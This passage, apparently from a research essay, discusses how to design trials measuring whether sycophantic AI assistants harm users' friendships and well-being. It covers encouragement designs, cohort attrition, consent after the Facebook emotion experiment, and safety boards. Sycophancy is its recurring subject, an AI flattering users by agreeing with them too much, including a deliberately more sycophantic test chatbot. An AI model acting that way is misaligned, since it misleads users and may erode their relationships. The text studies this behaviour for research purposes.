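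This calculation assumes that without the update, both sets of regions would have changed by the same amount. That is plausible if the company picks the order at random and there are many regions, but not if it starts with places where complaints are rising. The update also has to change sycophancy and little else, which was not true of the GPT-4o update in 2025. Once everyone has the new version, there is no comparison group, so a six-week rollout can show the effects of six weeks of difference but not those of a year.

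Many assistants let users choose a conversational style, so researchers could send a random half of users a message suggesting the franker setting. They would then compare everyone who got the message, including people who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. If the message makes an extra 15 per cent of people switch, and switching has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on them, the difference between the groups will be 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small takes about 18,000 people per group. Dividing the difference by 15 per cent gives the effect on people who switched because of the message.

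That estimate is valid only if the message affects people just by changing their setting. A message that warns "your assistant may be agreeing with you too much" could make Nora more sceptical even if she never opens the settings, so a neutral announcement of the feature would be safer. The result also wouldn't apply to people who refuse to switch, who may include those most attached to being agreed with.

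Cohort studies follow people without assigning them to a treatment. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the second survey reported less time with others in person and lower well-being. But intensity of use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second, after controlling for initial well-being and later use (−0.03, p = 0.51).

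The link Zhang and colleagues found therefore rests largely on answers people gave in the same survey, so reverse causation is possible. Because the researchers asked about time with others only once, they can't show whether it had fallen.

About 60 per cent of the original participants had left Prolific by the second survey, so the researchers couldn't contact them. They made up around 700 of the 743 people lost from the study, which is a strong argument for collecting email addresses and phone numbers. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who comes back, but it can't fully adjust for causes they didn't observe. They also couldn't tell how Character.AI had changed its models during the year.

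A cohort study can still estimate how common an outcome is, how much it varies and how many participants a trial would lose. Anyone planning the 13-month trial would need these figures.

### Consent and risk

In 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported an experiment in which Facebook had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Some users saw fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones, and the researchers checked whether the emotional tone of users' own posts changed in the same direction. The effects were tiny, at most about d = 0.02, but the study caused an outcry because the researchers had relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's general terms instead of asking for their consent. The journal later published an expression of concern about informed consent and the chance to opt out. Defenders replied that Facebook altered feeds all the time without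 telling anyone, and that criticising the one experiment it published would only encourage secrecy.

Companies already compare chatbot versions on their users, but a trial designed to find out whether a product damages friendships needs explicit consent. People who agree to a study of their relationships may differ from other users. If the company releases anonymous usage totals, researchers can at least compare participants' usage with everyone else's.

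Removing sycophancy is easier to justify than adding it. If sycophancy is harmful, adding it would harm people for the sake of research, whereas removing it leaves one group with the product they would have had anyway and gives the other a product that may be better. Removal is also closer to a decision that companies face. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbots' opening replies with those of 54 other models, the ordinary version was about as sycophantic as the average, and the more sycophantic version was far above it.

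A franker assistant could still hurt someone who is grieving or in despair, so the trial needs protections in both groups. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to end a conversation and report harm. People used it only for technical problems, which is reassuring about sudden distress, but they wouldn't use it to report gradual harm, such as losing touch with a friend. Akbulut and colleagues found in a pilot with 119 people that their chatbot sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions before the main study.

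An independent board should review the results by group on dates fixed in advance and be able to stop the trial. If it checked five times at the usual 5 per cent threshold, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of a false alarm when the versions did equally well, so it should require stronger evidence at the early checks. For rare and serious events, the board can't wait for a statistically clear difference and would have to read each case and judge whether the assistant contributed. With 6,400 people per group and a usual rate of 1 in 1,000, it would expect about six cases in each group, and a doubling to 13 in one of them could easily be chance.

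Excluding everyone with a history of mental illness would make the trial safer but leave out many of the people whom sycophancy might harm most. A compromise is to exclude only people in acute danger, refer them to help, and monitor others at higher risk more closely. If a participant becomes suicidal during the trial, the researchers should act at once, including by changing her chatbot, but still count her outcome in the group she was assigned to.

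### Depending on the company

Only the developer can supply different versions inside its own app and record what people received. According to the statement reproduced in beSpacific's *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, the 2020 election project had "unprecedented access to Meta platform data and algorithms" and safeguards for the integrity of the research. Such access requires the company's consent, and a developer has obvious reasons to refuse a study that might show its product breaks up friendships.

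If a developer agrees to a field study, the contract should specify the main outcome measure and the right to publish before anyone sees results. An outside body should hold the list of who got which version, and outside researchers should be able to rerun the analysis. Surveys run by a university would also be useful, because the company couldn't withhold the answers.

Publication can also take years. The 2020 project's papers on Facebook's feed came out in July 2023 and its deactivation study in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. A chatbot developer may replace its models several times in that period and will probably do so at least once during the trial.

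Freezing both versions for six months would keep the comparison consistent, but participants would be using an outdated assistant and might leave for a newer one. Researchers could instead update both versions together, maintain the difference in sycophancy through separate instructions or training, and measure that difference again after each update. If the developer made the default less sycophantic halfway through and the gap between the versions halved, the average gap over six months would be 75 per cent of the planned gap. If the effect shrank in proportion, the study would need about 1.8 times as many participants (1 / 0.75²) to detect it.
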